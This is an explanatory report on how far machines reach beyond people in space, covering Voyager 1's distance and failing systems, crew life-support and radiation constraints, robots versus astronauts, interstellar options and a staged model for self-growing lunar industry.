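# Whether machine technology could extend beyond the region human civilisation occupies

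## How far do machines reach beyond people today?

Machines operate in much more of space than people do. Spacecraft have flown past every planet in the Solar System and landed on Venus, Mars, several asteroids and Titan, Saturn's largest moon. People have gone no farther than the Moon. Engineers, astronomers and forecasters of the far future have asked whether machines could eventually maintain themselves, build things and multiply where nobody lives, first among the planets and later among the stars.

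*Machine reach* is the region where human-made machines operate, whether or not people are there. *Human reach* can mean either the region where people live or the larger region where people have travelled, and the size of the gap between machine and human reach depends heavily on which meaning is used.

### The distances

On 18 November 2026 Voyager 1, a probe launched in 1977, reached a distance of one light-day from Earth, which NASA gives as 25.9 billion kilometres. No other human-made object has gone as far. The greatest distance any person has travelled from Earth is 406,771 kilometres, according to Space Daily's *In April 2026, four Artemis II astronauts flew farther from Earth* (2026). The four astronauts reached it on 6 April 2026 as they looped around the far side of the Moon. The crew of Apollo 13 had held the previous record of 400,171 kilometres since 1970, according to Live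 Science's *The Artemis II astronauts have just flown farther from Earth*. The new record is about 6,600 kilometres farther, a distance Voyager 1 covers in six and a half minutes.

Voyager 1 is about 64,000 times as far from Earth as anyone has ever been. The ratio is far larger if human reach means where people live. The only people who live continuously away from the Earth's surface are the small crews of space stations, which orbit about 400 kilometres up. Voyager 1 is some 65 million times that far away.

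Because kilometres are awkward at this scale, astronomers use two larger units. The astronomical unit, used for distances among the planets, is the average distance between the Earth and the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Light crosses it in about eight minutes and 20 seconds (Greenwood, 2026, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*). Voyager 1 is about 173 astronomical units out (IBTimes UK, *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*). The light-year, used for distances between stars, is the distance light travels in a year, 9.46 trillion kilometres or about 63,000 astronomical units. Voyager 1 has covered 1/365 of a light-year in 49 years of flight.

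Radio travels at the speed of light too, so a machine's distance determines the *signal delay*, the time a signal takes to reach it. A reply takes the same time to return. In the table below, the delays for the Moon and Voyager 1 come from NASA, and the other values are standard in astronomy. The last row is approximate because the disc of the Galaxy has no sharp edge.

| Place | Distance from Earth | Signal delay, one way | Command and reply |
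|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |
| Voyager 1 | 25.9 billion km | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Nearest star, Proxima Centauri | 4.25 light-years | 4.25 years | 8.5 years |
| Far side of the Galaxy | about 75,000 light-years | about 75,000 years | about 150,000 years |

Proxima Centauri is about 1,550 times as far away as Voyager 1. At the probe's present speed of 61,155 kilometres an hour, a spacecraft would need roughly 75,000 years to get there. Neither Voyager 1 nor Voyager 2 is heading that way. The closest stellar encounter that EarthSky (2026) mentions is Voyager 2's pass within about 1.7 light-years of the small star Ross 248, about 40,000 years from now.

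### The condition of Voyager 1

Only working machines count towards machine reach, so its outer limit currently depends on one old spacecraft, which is in poor condition.

Voyager 1 runs on a radioisotope generator, which turns the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity. Its output drops by about 4 watts each year. Universe Today's *'Big Bang' Fix Puts Voyager Across the 'One Light-Day' Mark* puts the current output at a little over 200 watts, about enough for an electric blanket. Engineers have switched off equipment to save power. The probe carried ten instruments at launch, but only two, a magnetometer and a plasma wave detector, have been in use since NASA shut down a charged-particle detector in April 2026.

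In September 2026 the engineers found some more power to save. They turned off three devices and turned on three thriftier substitutes, all at the same moment, because the devices also help to keep the spacecraft warm. A piecemeal swap would have left the heat badly distributed. Without the change, another instrument would have had to go as early as summer 2027, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause*. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which manages the mission.)

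Then, on 14 November, four days before the light-day milestone, usable data stopped arriving from Voyager 1. The Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of large antennas, still receives the carrier signal, the plain radio tone that normally bears the data, so the transmitter works and the antenna points at Earth. The suspected source of the fault is the flight data subsystem, the computer that gathers and formats readings before transmission. NASA (2024) traced a similar loss of data, which began in November 2023, to the same computer, and engineers had restored normal science operations by June 2024. This time NASA was still looking for the cause on 27 November, and *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reported no repair as of 2 December.

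The probe's thrusters may fail before its power runs out. Joe Westlake, who directs the NASA division responsible for the probe, told Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, that power was "probably one of our last concerns". He was more worried about a diaphragm in a fuel tank, which is breaking up and could clog the thrusters. Without working thrusters, the probe could not keep its antenna pointed at the Earth and would lose contact, however much plutonium it had left.

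### Where the working machines are

The two Voyagers are the only craft operating beyond the heliosphere, the Sun's bubble of particles and magnetic fields (Strickland, 2025, *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026*). Voyager 1 crossed the boundary in 2012 and Voyager 2 in 2018. Pioneer 10 and Pioneer 11, two older probes also on their way out of the Solar System, no longer add to machine reach because they have gone silent.

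New Horizons, which passed Pluto in 2015, is the only other functioning spacecraft leaving the heliosphere. It is crossing the Kuiper Belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune. There are more missions closer in. The list describes the situation at the end of 2025 unless it gives a later date, and some of these missions will have moved on or ended since.

- **Jupiter and the asteroids.** Europe's Juice and NASA's Europa Clipper were on their way to Jupiter. Several other probes were bound for asteroids, among them NASA's Lucy and Psyche, Europe's Hera and China's Tianwen-2.
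- **Mars.** NASA had the rovers Curiosity and Perseverance on the surface. In November 2026 it had two working orbiters, Mars Odyssey and Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, each more than 20 years old by Foust's account. Europe, China and the United Arab Emirates had orbiters there as well.
- **The inner Solar System.** Parker Solar Probe and Solar Orbiter were circling the Sun. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission, was due to enter orbit around Mercury in November 2026.
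- **The Moon.** American, Indian and South Korean orbiters were at work, along with Chinese spacecraft.
- **Earth orbit.** Well over ten thousand satellites were in service.

At the end of 2025 no working spacecraft orbited Venus, Saturn, Uranus or Neptune, although probes have visited all four. Machines are spread unevenly between the Earth and Voyager 1, the most distant of them. Many orbit close to the Earth, some are thinly scattered across the inner Solar System, and beyond that there are only a few lone craft on diverging paths.

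### Four degrees of independence

A machine can be a light-day away from people and still need them to run it. NASA listens to Voyager 1 every day and sends it commands every week, and Foust puts the cost of the two Voyagers at about $5–7 million a year. This report therefore separates four degrees of independence from people. The scale was devised for this report and is not an engineering standard, and one machine can fit more than one description.

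**Some machines are operated from Earth.** People choose what the machine does and send it instructions. In 2024, for example, engineers on Earth worked out that a memory chip on Voyager 1 had failed, then sent commands that moved the affected software elsewhere in its memory. The repair took months, partly because they had to wait almost two days for a response to each command.

Machines can act alone for a time, handling some situations by following rules that people wrote in advance. In October 2026 the Deep Space Network lost Voyager 1's signal, which returned 48 hours later, before anyone had sent a command to fix it. JPL has so far established that one group of thrusters went offline and their backups switched on. The probe's computers make that swap automatically when they detect a fault, then keep the spacecraft stable until engineers can investigate. In a milder case, the Artemis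 II capsule's onboard systems kept running while it was out of contact behind the Moon for around 40 minutes, though four astronauts were aboard (IBTimes UK, *Apollo 13's Triumph Meets Its Match*, 2026).

Signal delay makes some independence of this kind unavoidable. If a fault can ruin a spacecraft in an hour and a command takes a day to arrive, the remedy has to be on board already.

A machine **maintains itself** if it replaces whatever wears out and renews its own supply of energy for as long as it can find materials and power. Voyager 1 can switch to backup thrusters, but these are a finite stock of spares that people installed in the 1970s. The probe cannot make a new diaphragm for its fuel tank or fresh plutonium for its generator.

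**Copying itself.** The machine builds a working copy of itself, including the ability to copy again, from materials it finds.

Every machine in space today is operated from Earth or acts alone for a time, and most do both. Better software can make the periods of independence much longer. Maintenance takes more than software, because a machine that outlasts its parts must be able to make new ones. Copying requires that ability for the whole machine, so it comes last. This order follows difficulty, but it is not strict. A machine might copy itself before it wore out without being able to repair anything, much as a short-lived insect does.

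### Radius, sites and industry

How far machines reach depends on whether reach means the distance to the farthest working machine, the number of places where machines work, or how much they can produce there.

Of these measures, radius makes machine reach look greatest, but it is also the most fragile because it depends on a single probe. If Voyager 1 fails permanently, the radius will shrink to the distance of Voyager 2, which is not due to reach a light-day until November 2035. If both fail, it will shrink to the distance of New Horizons, which is well under half as far out as Voyager 1. Nicky Fox, NASA's associate administrator for science, has said that New Horizons may not have enough power to keep working until it reaches interstellar space. Foust adds that NASA has nothing in development to follow it into the distant outer Solar System, though there is a Chinese proposal called Shensuo.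 The radius could well be smaller in 2040 than it is now.

The number of sites is a better measure of how well the whole enterprise would survive an accident, since losing an orbiter at Mars would not affect the Moon's orbiters. But it doesn't measure growth, because a site with a 20-year-old orbiter counts the same as one with a city-sized factory.

The relevant measure for growth is industrial capacity, meaning the power machines have at a site and the materials they can turn into useful products. By this measure, machines have almost no lead over people. Voyager 1 has 200 watts, while the world's power stations generate about 3.5 trillion watts on average, about 17 billion times as much, and nearly all the machinery that uses that power is on Earth. No robotic spacecraft makes its own spare parts.

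The measures can also change independently. A fleet of tiny probes that flew past Proxima Centauri would increase the radius more than a thousandfold without adding any industry. A factory on the Moon, which people have already visited, would leave the radius unchanged, but if it made most of its own parts, it would bring machines much closer to lasting without people.

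## Why do machines get farther than people, and could people catch up?

A robotic spacecraft needs electricity, a radio, a way to steer and some protection from heat and cold. A crewed spacecraft needs all of these and must also keep its passengers alive and, normally, bring them home. This makes crewed missions heavier and more expensive, and people are less willing to risk them, so machines usually go first.

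### What a crew has to carry

People need air at a suitable pressure, while most of a robotic probe's equipment works without any air. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) sets a target of 145 to 155 millimetres of mercury for the oxygen, close to its pressure at sea level on Earth. A second gas such as nitrogen must make up more than 30% of the mixture, because things burn too easily in pure oxygen. The cabin has to hold this air against the vacuum outside for the whole trip, ideally at 20 to 25°C.

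People also use up supplies every day. *Logistics Rates and Assumptions For Future Human Spaceflight Missions Beyond LEO* (Lynch, Goodliff and colleagues, 2023) lists the rates that NASA uses to plan missions, for an 82-kilogram astronaut. These rates are probably a little high, because *Astronaut Mass Balance for Long Duration Missions* (Ewert and Stromgren, 2019) gives the same figures for oxygen and drinking water and describes its values as intentionally conservative. The last column applies the rates to an 850-day Mars mission with a crew of four, described in *Overview of Crew Operations for Transit to Mars*.

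| Supply | Kilograms per person per day | Tonnes for four people over 850 days |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.89 | 3.0 |
| Drinking water | 2.79 | 9.5 |
| Water to add to dried food | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Water for washing and flushing | 0.70 | 2.4 |
| Food, with its packaging | 2.39 | 8.1 |
| **Total** | **7.27** | **24.7** |

Clothes, medicines, tanks and spare parts add to the total. In a worked example, Lynch and colleagues calculate that two people making four spacewalks over two weeks need 437 kilograms, excluding spare parts. That is 15.6 kilograms per person per day, about double the rate in the table.

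Recycling can remove most of the water and oxygen from the total. The International Space Station condenses breath and sweat out of the air, distils urine and can make water from exhaled carbon dioxide. Ewert and Stromgren calculate that a system of this type could recover 5.33 kilograms of water per person per day. Each person would need 5.03 kilograms, including the water split to make oxygen. Recovery can exceed need because food adds water. In practice, leaks, spacewalks and breakdowns use up that small margin, and the station still needs deliveries of water. The equipment also needs spares, and planners have to pack more of them to reduce the risk of running out. The 8.1 tonnes of food stay in the total because nobody yet grows more than a little food in space.

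A mission to Mars can be much lighter if it carries a machine instead of a crew. The Curiosity rover weighs about 900 kilograms, and its whole spacecraft, including the heat shield, landing system and fuel, weighed about 3.9 tonnes at launch. The crew's food alone would weigh twice as much as that spacecraft, and their supplies without recycling would weigh six times as much, not counting a cabin or a landing vehicle. Curiosity has also been operating on Mars since 2012, about six times as long as the crew's entire mission.

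The journey home adds more weight. In NASA's plan, two of the four astronauts would spend 30 Martian days on the surface while the other two stayed in orbit. Three landers, each able to deliver about 25 tonnes, would go ahead of them. Much of that cargo is the rocket and propellant for getting the two explorers off the planet, which Curiosity doesn't need because it will stay on Mars.

A crew on the way to Mars cannot turn back quickly if someone falls ill, and a reply from a doctor on Earth might take 45 minutes to arrive. So the ship has to carry its own medical care. It must also have exercise equipment, because NASA recommends 90 minutes of exercise a day on missions longer than 30 days.

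Societies also accept more risk with machines than with people. Astrobotic, a company in Pittsburgh, failed in its first attempt at a Moon landing in 2024 and prepared another. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, seven astronauts died, and NASA did not fly another shuttle until July 2005. Engineers can learn from losing cheap probes, but a crewed programme has to get nearly everything right while people are aboard.

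### The radiation dose

Extra equipment reduces radiation less than it reduces other hazards. Outside the Earth's magnetic field, astronauts receive a steady dose from galactic cosmic rays (fast atomic nuclei from beyond the Solar System) and occasional bursts from solar storms. Doses are measured in sieverts, a unit weighted for biological harm, or millisieverts (mSv), which are thousandths of a sievert. People on the Earth's surface receive about 2.4 mSv of natural radiation a year, according to *Space radiation health risks to hematopoietic, neural, and gastrointestinal systems in astronauts*.

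Curiosity carried a detector that measured radiation during the flight to Mars and then on the surface. The paper reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Curiosity tells all about Mars' radiation environment* uses these measurements to estimate the dose for a crew that spends 180 days travelling each way and 500 days on Mars. The total is about 1,010 mSv, as much as a person on Earth would receive in 420 years, and about two-thirds of it comes from the flights. The daily dose falls from about 1.8 mSv in flight to 0.64 mSv on the surface, mainly because the planet blocks radiation from below.

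NASA's *Design for Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2023) limits an astronaut's career radiation dose to 600 mSv, regardless of age or sex. That dose carries an average added risk of about 3% of dying from cancer. One Mars trip of the kind just described would exceed the limit by two-thirds, so NASA would probably need waivers for the crew, according to Scientific American's *New Space Radiation Limits Needed for NASA Astronauts, Report Says*.

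The radiation dose depends heavily on timing, because an active Sun keeps out some of the cosmic rays. Detectors flew around the Moon in 2022 on Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight. *First evaluation of wearable radiation protection for human deep space exploration* uses their readings to derive a dose of about 2.0 mSv a day when the Sun is quietest and 0.6 mSv when it is most active. At these rates, an astronaut would reach the career limit after about 300 days in deep space at the quiet end of the solar cycle, or about 975 days at the active end. A crew could perhaps complete the 850-day mission within the limit if solar activity stayed near its peak throughout, but solar storms are also more likely then.

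Solar storms are easier to shield against than cosmic rays. In one NASA calculation for a capsule beyond Earth orbit, rearranging water bags and stores into a shelter cut each astronaut's dose for the trip out from more than 200 mSv to under 70 mSv. Cosmic rays are much more penetrating, and they produce further radiation when they strike the shield. According to NASA's guidance, the average benefit of the usual shielding materials is only 7%. The Artemis I readings are somewhat more encouraging. *Space radiation measurements during the Artemis I lunar mission* reports about 30% less harmful radiation where the shielding was about 80% heavier. But that much extra shielding would add about 20 tonnes to a cabin with 100 square metres of outer wall.

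The 600 mSv limit is a policy that could be changed. If risk rises in proportion to dose, 1,010 mSv carries about a 5% risk of fatal cancer, which many volunteers would accept. Radiation makes a first visit to Mars a hard decision but doesn't rule it out.

### Robots or astronauts?

The astronomer and writer Donald Goldsmith and the astrophysicist Martin Rees argue in *The End of Astronauts* (2022) that governments should stop sending people into space and leave exploration to robots. Robots cost much less, put nobody's life in danger and keep getting better, while the human body's needs stay the same. People also bring microbes, which could spoil the search for life on Mars. Goldsmith and Rees would leave human spaceflight to adventurers who accept a high risk and spend private money.

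The best-known reply is that people on the spot get far more done in a day than machines do. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford made this case in *Dispelling the Myth of Robotic Efficiency* (2012). The Apollo 17 astronauts drove nearly 36 kilometres on the Moon in three days in 1972, while the Mars rover Opportunity took more than nine years to drive as far. The Apollo crews brought home 382 kilograms of rock and soil, and all the robotic missions to the Moon since have returned about 4 kilograms. Steve Squyres, the chief scientist of the Opportunity mission, has estimated that a person would need less than a minute to do most of what a rover can do in a perfect day.

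I think these facts are right but they leave out how many days each side gets.

 

In the plan above, two people spend 30 Martian days on the surface. To match what one rover does in 14 years, each of them would have to do about 83 rover-days of work every day. At Squyres's rate that takes less than an hour and a half, so the astronauts would easily outdo one rover. But the three landers sent ahead for that crew could carry the mass of about 80 Curiosity rovers. If all 80 lasted 14 years, they would do more than two astronauts could in 30 days of working round the clock. In a 500-day stay the astronauts would do more than the rovers, though they would need more cargo. This estimate is crude, since it assumes that people on Earth could run 80 rovers at once and that more rover time can replace a geologist's judgement. Still, it suggests that a short visit is a poor use of the mass, and that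 the case for astronauts improves the longer they stay.

### Doubts about settlement

Settling permanently in space raises different problems. In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith stress how little anyone knows about having children away from Earth. They had set out to write a hopeful book about space settlement but ended up sceptical. Mars has 38% of the Earth's gravity and the Moon 17%. The longest anyone has lived in either is the three days the Apollo 17 astronauts spent on the Moon. Nobody knows whether a pregnancy would go well in such gravity, or whether a child would grow up healthy.

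The Weinersmiths also doubt that settlers could keep a closed habitat going. The best-known attempt is Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona where eight people lived for two years from 1991. They grew most of their food but went hungry, and the oxygen fell so far that the managers had to pump more in. The Weinersmiths also argue that rival settlements could quarrel over the few good sites, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory, and that no known product of Mars would pay for a city there.

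Supporters of settlement have reasonable answers to some of these problems. Robert Zubrin, an engineer and the founder of the Mars Society, has argued since the 1990s that settlers should make their fuel, air and building materials from what Mars provides. Soil can also shield settlers from radiation. An unprotected settler would pass NASA's career limit in about two and a half years, but the Curiosity measurements imply that cosmic rays are no longer the main source of radiation about three metres underground. Biosphere 2 was a single early attempt, and engineers could build better versions on Earth at modest cost.

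The question about children has no such answer yet, but experiments could provide one, starting with animals bred over several generations in a rotating habitat that imitates Martian gravity. The Weinersmiths do not rule out settlement. They want decades of research first and then a large, well-prepared move, so they disagree with the enthusiasts partly about timing.

### Where the crewed plans stand

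Under the schedule NASA (2026) set out on 23 October, Artemis III will take four astronauts into Earth orbit in 2027 to practise docking with lunar landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. Artemis IV is due to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, the first landing since 1972. China plans its own crewed landing by 2030.

NASA also wants a permanent base near the Moon's south pole. The first launch, with no people aboard, was due by the end of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA says it will build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026). Rovers, landers and orbiters will follow, and a vehicle for the first astronauts should be there before they arrive. So even a programme designed to put people on the Moon will start by sending more machines, which will increase their lead over people there.

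Mars is much further off. NASA's October update mentions a first crewed mission but gives no date, and *Space radiation health risks to hematopoietic, neural, and gastrointestinal systems in astronauts* describes mid-century as the target. All of these dates could slip.

### Ways to follow machines to the stars

A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light, about 175 times as fast as Voyager 1, would take 425 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star. Ivliev (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a biological colony would need medical care, reproduction and government as well as life support and heavy shielding. A machine can lie dormant, and its owners can launch many probes and expect to lose some. His example probe weighs 10 kilograms, about as much as one astronaut's supplies for a day and a half.

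Wright and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, agree that the trip would probably be easier for robots, but say the argument for this "may, however, be overstated". Human expansion doesn't require living adults to be awake for the journey, or even to make it.

A generation ship would carry a community whose distant descendants would reach the destination. At 1% of light speed, the trip would take about four centuries, and about 17 generations would live and die on board. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but with regular deliveries from Earth, and no single stay in space has lasted longer than 437 days. The people on a generation ship would have to grow their own food, because packed meals for even 100 people would weigh about 37,000 tonnes. They would also have to make their own spare parts and keep a small society from collapsing.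 Nobody has demonstrated any of this, and no human has been born in space.

**Suspended animation** would let the original travellers sleep through the journey. Surgeons can briefly stop a patient's circulation by cooling the body, and in 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported storing rat kidneys at very low temperatures for up to 100 days, then warming and successfully transplanting them. A whole person is far harder to cool and warm evenly without damage, and nobody has revived one from long-term cold storage. Living cells repair much of the damage radiation causes, but frozen cells cannot, so it would build up. At the rate measured on the way to Mars, the travellers would receive about 285 sieverts over 425 years. A sudden dose of 4 or 5 sieverts kills about half of those exposed, so the sleepers would need very thick shielding.

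**Sending embryos or genomes and raising children on arrival** would avoid most of that weight, since thousands of frozen embryos fit in a small container that is much easier to shield. In 2025 a healthy baby was born in the United States from an embryo frozen for more than 30 years. Artificial wombs are less advanced. In 2017 a team in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks, but no one has grown a human or any other mammal from embryo to birth outside a body. Sending only the genome, as data, would also require machines to build a living human cell from it. Machines would then have to raise the first children without human adults, which nobody has tried and many people would consider wrong. Machines would still have to arrive first to build a safe home.

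**Running human minds on computers** would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to reproduce how it works in software. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, and computer models based on it reproduce some of the fly's responses. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. No one can yet scan a human brain in enough detail, and a wiring map alone does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning. It is an open question whether such a program would be conscious, or would be the same person as the one scanned.

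If this last method worked, the gap would disappear because the traveller would itself be a machine. It would run on electronics, need power and replacement parts instead of air and food, and be able to go wherever a suitable computer could go. Whether this extended human reach would depend on whether the program counted as a person, which engineering could not settle.

### When the gap would last

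On the Moon and Mars, the gap between machines and people is temporary if settlers can grow their own food, live under soil and raise healthy children, and if someone funds them until they can support themselves. If children do not thrive in low gravity, people could still visit or work there for years at a time, but the population would depend on new arrivals from Earth or on rotating habitats. Only machines are likely to operate in other places, such as the surface of Venus, which is hot enough to melt lead.

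People could also settle one world after another and still not catch up, because machines can keep moving on. People will trail machines between the stars for as long as travellers have to be living adults. If machines could raise people from embryos, the delay at each new star might shrink to the few decades needed to build a home and bring up the first generation, provided that whoever sent the machines wanted people there.

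## Could machines run industry off Earth without people on site?

A spacecraft that only takes measurements can run on the supplies it carried from Earth. A mine or factory can't do that for long, because it consumes material and wears out its tools, and a person or machine has to decide every day how to respond. So far, engineers have made more progress on automating those decisions than on supplying the material.

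### What a Mars rover decides

Because of the signal delay, nobody can steer a Mars rover live. People on Earth send a plan, and the rover decides how to follow it. Perseverance, a NASA rover that landed in 2021, photographs the ground ahead, maps its bumps and slopes, compares possible paths and steers along a safe one without stopping for advice. In its first Martian year, nearly two Earth years, its navigation software checked the ground for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it drove. The rover once drove about 700 metres without anyone reviewing the route. It can also find rocks that fit a description from the scientists and analyse them with a laser.

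People still choose where the rover goes and what it studies, plan most of what its arm does, and diagnose the faults it reports. They have also planned rover routes for 28 years. They mark each route with waypoints, fixed positions where the rover takes up new instructions. According to NASA, these are usually no more than 100 metres apart.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints from an AI system instead. Engineers at JPL gave Claude, a model from Anthropic, the orbital images and slope data that human planners use. Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples and plotted a continuous route past them. It also wrote the rover's commands, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000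 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

This was a real advance in planning, but Claude was running on Earth. It took over a job from people in California and did not make the rover any more independent. Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's exploration systems, hopes to see such software on board rovers and helicopters. Two drives are a small sample, and driving is relatively easy to automate because a rover that meets something unexpected can stop and wait for help, which is much harder to do with a furnace full of molten rock.

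### From soil to a finished part

Local resource use means making fuel, materials or parts from what is available on site instead of shipping them from Earth. On the Moon the main raw material is regolith, the layer of dust and broken rock that covers the surface. To make a metal bracket, machines would have to dig up regolith, concentrate the useful minerals, remove their oxygen, and shape the metal that remains.

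Digging has the longest record. In 2020 and 2024, China's Chang'e-5 and Chang'e-6 landers drilled and scooped up a total of about 3.7 kilograms of lunar soil and sent it to Earth. In March 2025 Blue Ghost, a lander from the Texas company Firefly Aerospace, drilled about a metre into the Moon and used jets of nitrogen to blow soil into a container. Another American lander fell on its side a few days later, and the NASA drill on board operated without touching the ground.

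All of these were sampling tools. The small lunar factory described below would need 20 kilograms of soil an hour, and would use up both Chinese samples in 11 minutes. Excavators of that capacity exist only on Earth. NASA engineers designed one prototype, called IPEx, to dig up to 10 tonnes in 11 days. Its drums turn in opposite directions so that their forces cancel, because a digger on the Moon has only a sixth of its Earth weight to hold it in place.

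Work on concentrating the useful minerals in lunar soil has barely begun. Some methods of making oxygen and iron work best on ilmenite, an oxide of iron and titanium that makes up only a small part of most lunar soils. Magnets or electrically charged plates can separate it from the rest, and NASA researchers have tried charged plates aboard aircraft that simulate lunar gravity for a few seconds at a time. On the Moon, Blue Ghost's device sorted its small sample, which is about the most anyone has done there. Nobody has mined the ice near the lunar poles, which would require machines to heat the soil and trap the vapour.

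Chemical reduction, the removal of oxygen, has been done on Mars. MOXIE, an instrument inside Perseverance, drew in Martian air, which is about 95% carbon dioxide. It compressed the gas, heated it to about 800°C and passed it through ceramic cells, where an electric current removed one oxygen atom from each molecule, leaving carbon monoxide. In 16 runs between April 2021 and August 2023, it made 122 grams of oxygen, enough for one astronaut to breathe for a little over three hours.

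MOXIE's best rate was 12 grams of oxygen an hour, twice NASA's goal, at a purity of at least 98%. But a rocket that lifted four astronauts off Mars would need about 25 tonnes of oxygen, which MOXIE would take nearly 240 years to make. A plant would have to work about 200 times as fast to make that much in 14 months. It would also have to run more or less continuously, whereas MOXIE ran for short periods that people on Earth had scheduled.

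Lunar soil is harder to use as a raw material than air, which a pump can move. It is more than 40% oxygen by weight, but the oxygen is bound in minerals, and so far engineers have extracted it only on Earth. NASA and its partners tested small oxygen plants on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, in 2008 and 2010 (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*). The methods then available used hydrogen or carbon to pull oxygen out of hot soil. In 2023 a NASA team extracted oxygen with carbon in a vacuum chamber, using imitation lunar soil and a laser in place of concentrated sunlight. Electrolysis in molten salt extracts more. A European group used it to remove 96% of the oxygen from imitation soil, leaving a powder of mixed metals.

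The remaining step is shaping material into parts. No machine has yet made a useful part on another world from material it found there. The International Space Station has had a 3D printer for plastic since 2014 and one for metal since 2024, but both used feedstock from Earth. The space company Blue Origin announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells from imitation lunar soil in a laboratory on Earth. China wants to try making bricks on the Moon with its Chang'e-8 lander around the end of the decade.

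Even if every step worked on its own, the steps would have to work together. If five machines stand in a line, each runs 90% of the time, and a stoppage in any of them halts the rest, the whole line runs only 59% of the time. Stockpiles between the machines would reduce the lost time, but jams would still have to be cleared, and in most tests so far an engineer standing next to the equipment has done that.

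### Growing a factory on the Moon

The obvious way to start is to send a *seed factory*, the smallest set of machines that can grow into a larger industry. A 1980 NASA study estimated that a seed able to copy itself would have a mass of 100 tonnes. In 2013 Philip Metzger, then a physicist at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, and three colleagues there proposed a lighter seed that could not copy itself. It would make crude machines, which would make somewhat better ones, and Earth would supply the difficult parts until the machines on the Moon could make those too.

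The first set of machines in Metzger and colleagues' model weighs 7.7 tonnes. It includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots for assembly and a power station. The set draws 64 kilowatts and turns 20 kilograms of soil an hour into 4 kilograms of parts. People on Earth operate the robots at first. The signal delay of about 2.5 seconds makes fine work awkward, so each operator controls a virtual copy of the robot in a virtual copy of its surroundings, and the real robot imitates the virtual one.

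The second generation of machines is worse than the first because its metal is a poor alloy, so its parts must be 2.5 times as heavy to be strong enough. Metzger and colleagues compare this to landing with modern tools, building the machinery of the 1700s, and advancing to that of the 2000s within a few decades. They expect this to go much faster than it did the first time because the technology has already been invented.

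| Generation | Control | New products on the Moon | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People operate the machines | Gases, water, crude metal, ceramics, solar cells | Everything, inside finished machines |
| 2 | People operate the machines | The same, in larger amounts | Complete electronics boxes |
| 2.5 | People operate the machines | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals | Boxes, apart from a few crude components |
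| 3 | Mostly people, with trials of autonomy | More chemicals, simple fabrics, circuit boards | 10% |
| 4 | Autonomy under close supervision | Advanced materials, machines for making chips | 5% |
| 5 | Autonomy under loose supervision | Computer chips, robots for export | 1% |
| 6 | Nearly full autonomy | Everything the industry needs | None |

In the cheapest version, rockets land 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In a faster version, they land 41 tonnes, and the Moon ends up with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. The only difference is that the cheapest version runs its factories at half speed, which makes the final industry about 256 times smaller because each generation of equipment builds the next and every delay compounds.

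By the fifth generation, the model's industry uses about 32 megawatts, as much as a small town. If the same compounding continued and that use tripled every year, Metzger and colleagues calculate, it would overtake the energy use of the United States 11 years later and exceed it a millionfold 12 years after that. They expect the industry to have moved to the asteroids by then, since the Moon's ice would run short. However, the steady tripling over 23 years is an assumption that the equipment list does not guarantee.

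### How the assumptions have fared

Manufacturing speed matters most. With power for 70% of the time, the first set could make about 25 tonnes of parts a year, enough to replace itself about two and a half times in two years, even with the heavier second-generation designs. This assumes that each printer produces half a kilogram an hour, but commercial printers of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15. At those rates, each generation might need 10 years. On Earth, large industrial printers that melt metal wire now exceed the assumed rate, laying down several kilograms an hour, but they use clean, uniform wire from a steelworks. Lunar machines would have to make their own.

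Sunlight matters almost as much. A site in near-permanent sunshine close to a pole could run 70% of the time, and one nearer the equator 40%. In the model, the drop from 70% to 40% shrinks the industry more than tenfold, which makes the few bright ridges at the poles very valuable.

Launch prices have fallen roughly as Metzger and colleagues hoped. They started from $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit and expected $1,500 to $2,400 before long. Prices are now $1,500 to $2,900, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Metzger and colleagues' rule of thumb is that landing one kilogram near a lunar pole requires launching four into orbit. Landing 12 tonnes would therefore require launching 48 tonnes, which would now cost about $70 million to $140 million. Their model includes no figures for the additional costs of the lander, the journey to the Moon, developing the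 machines and paying the operators.

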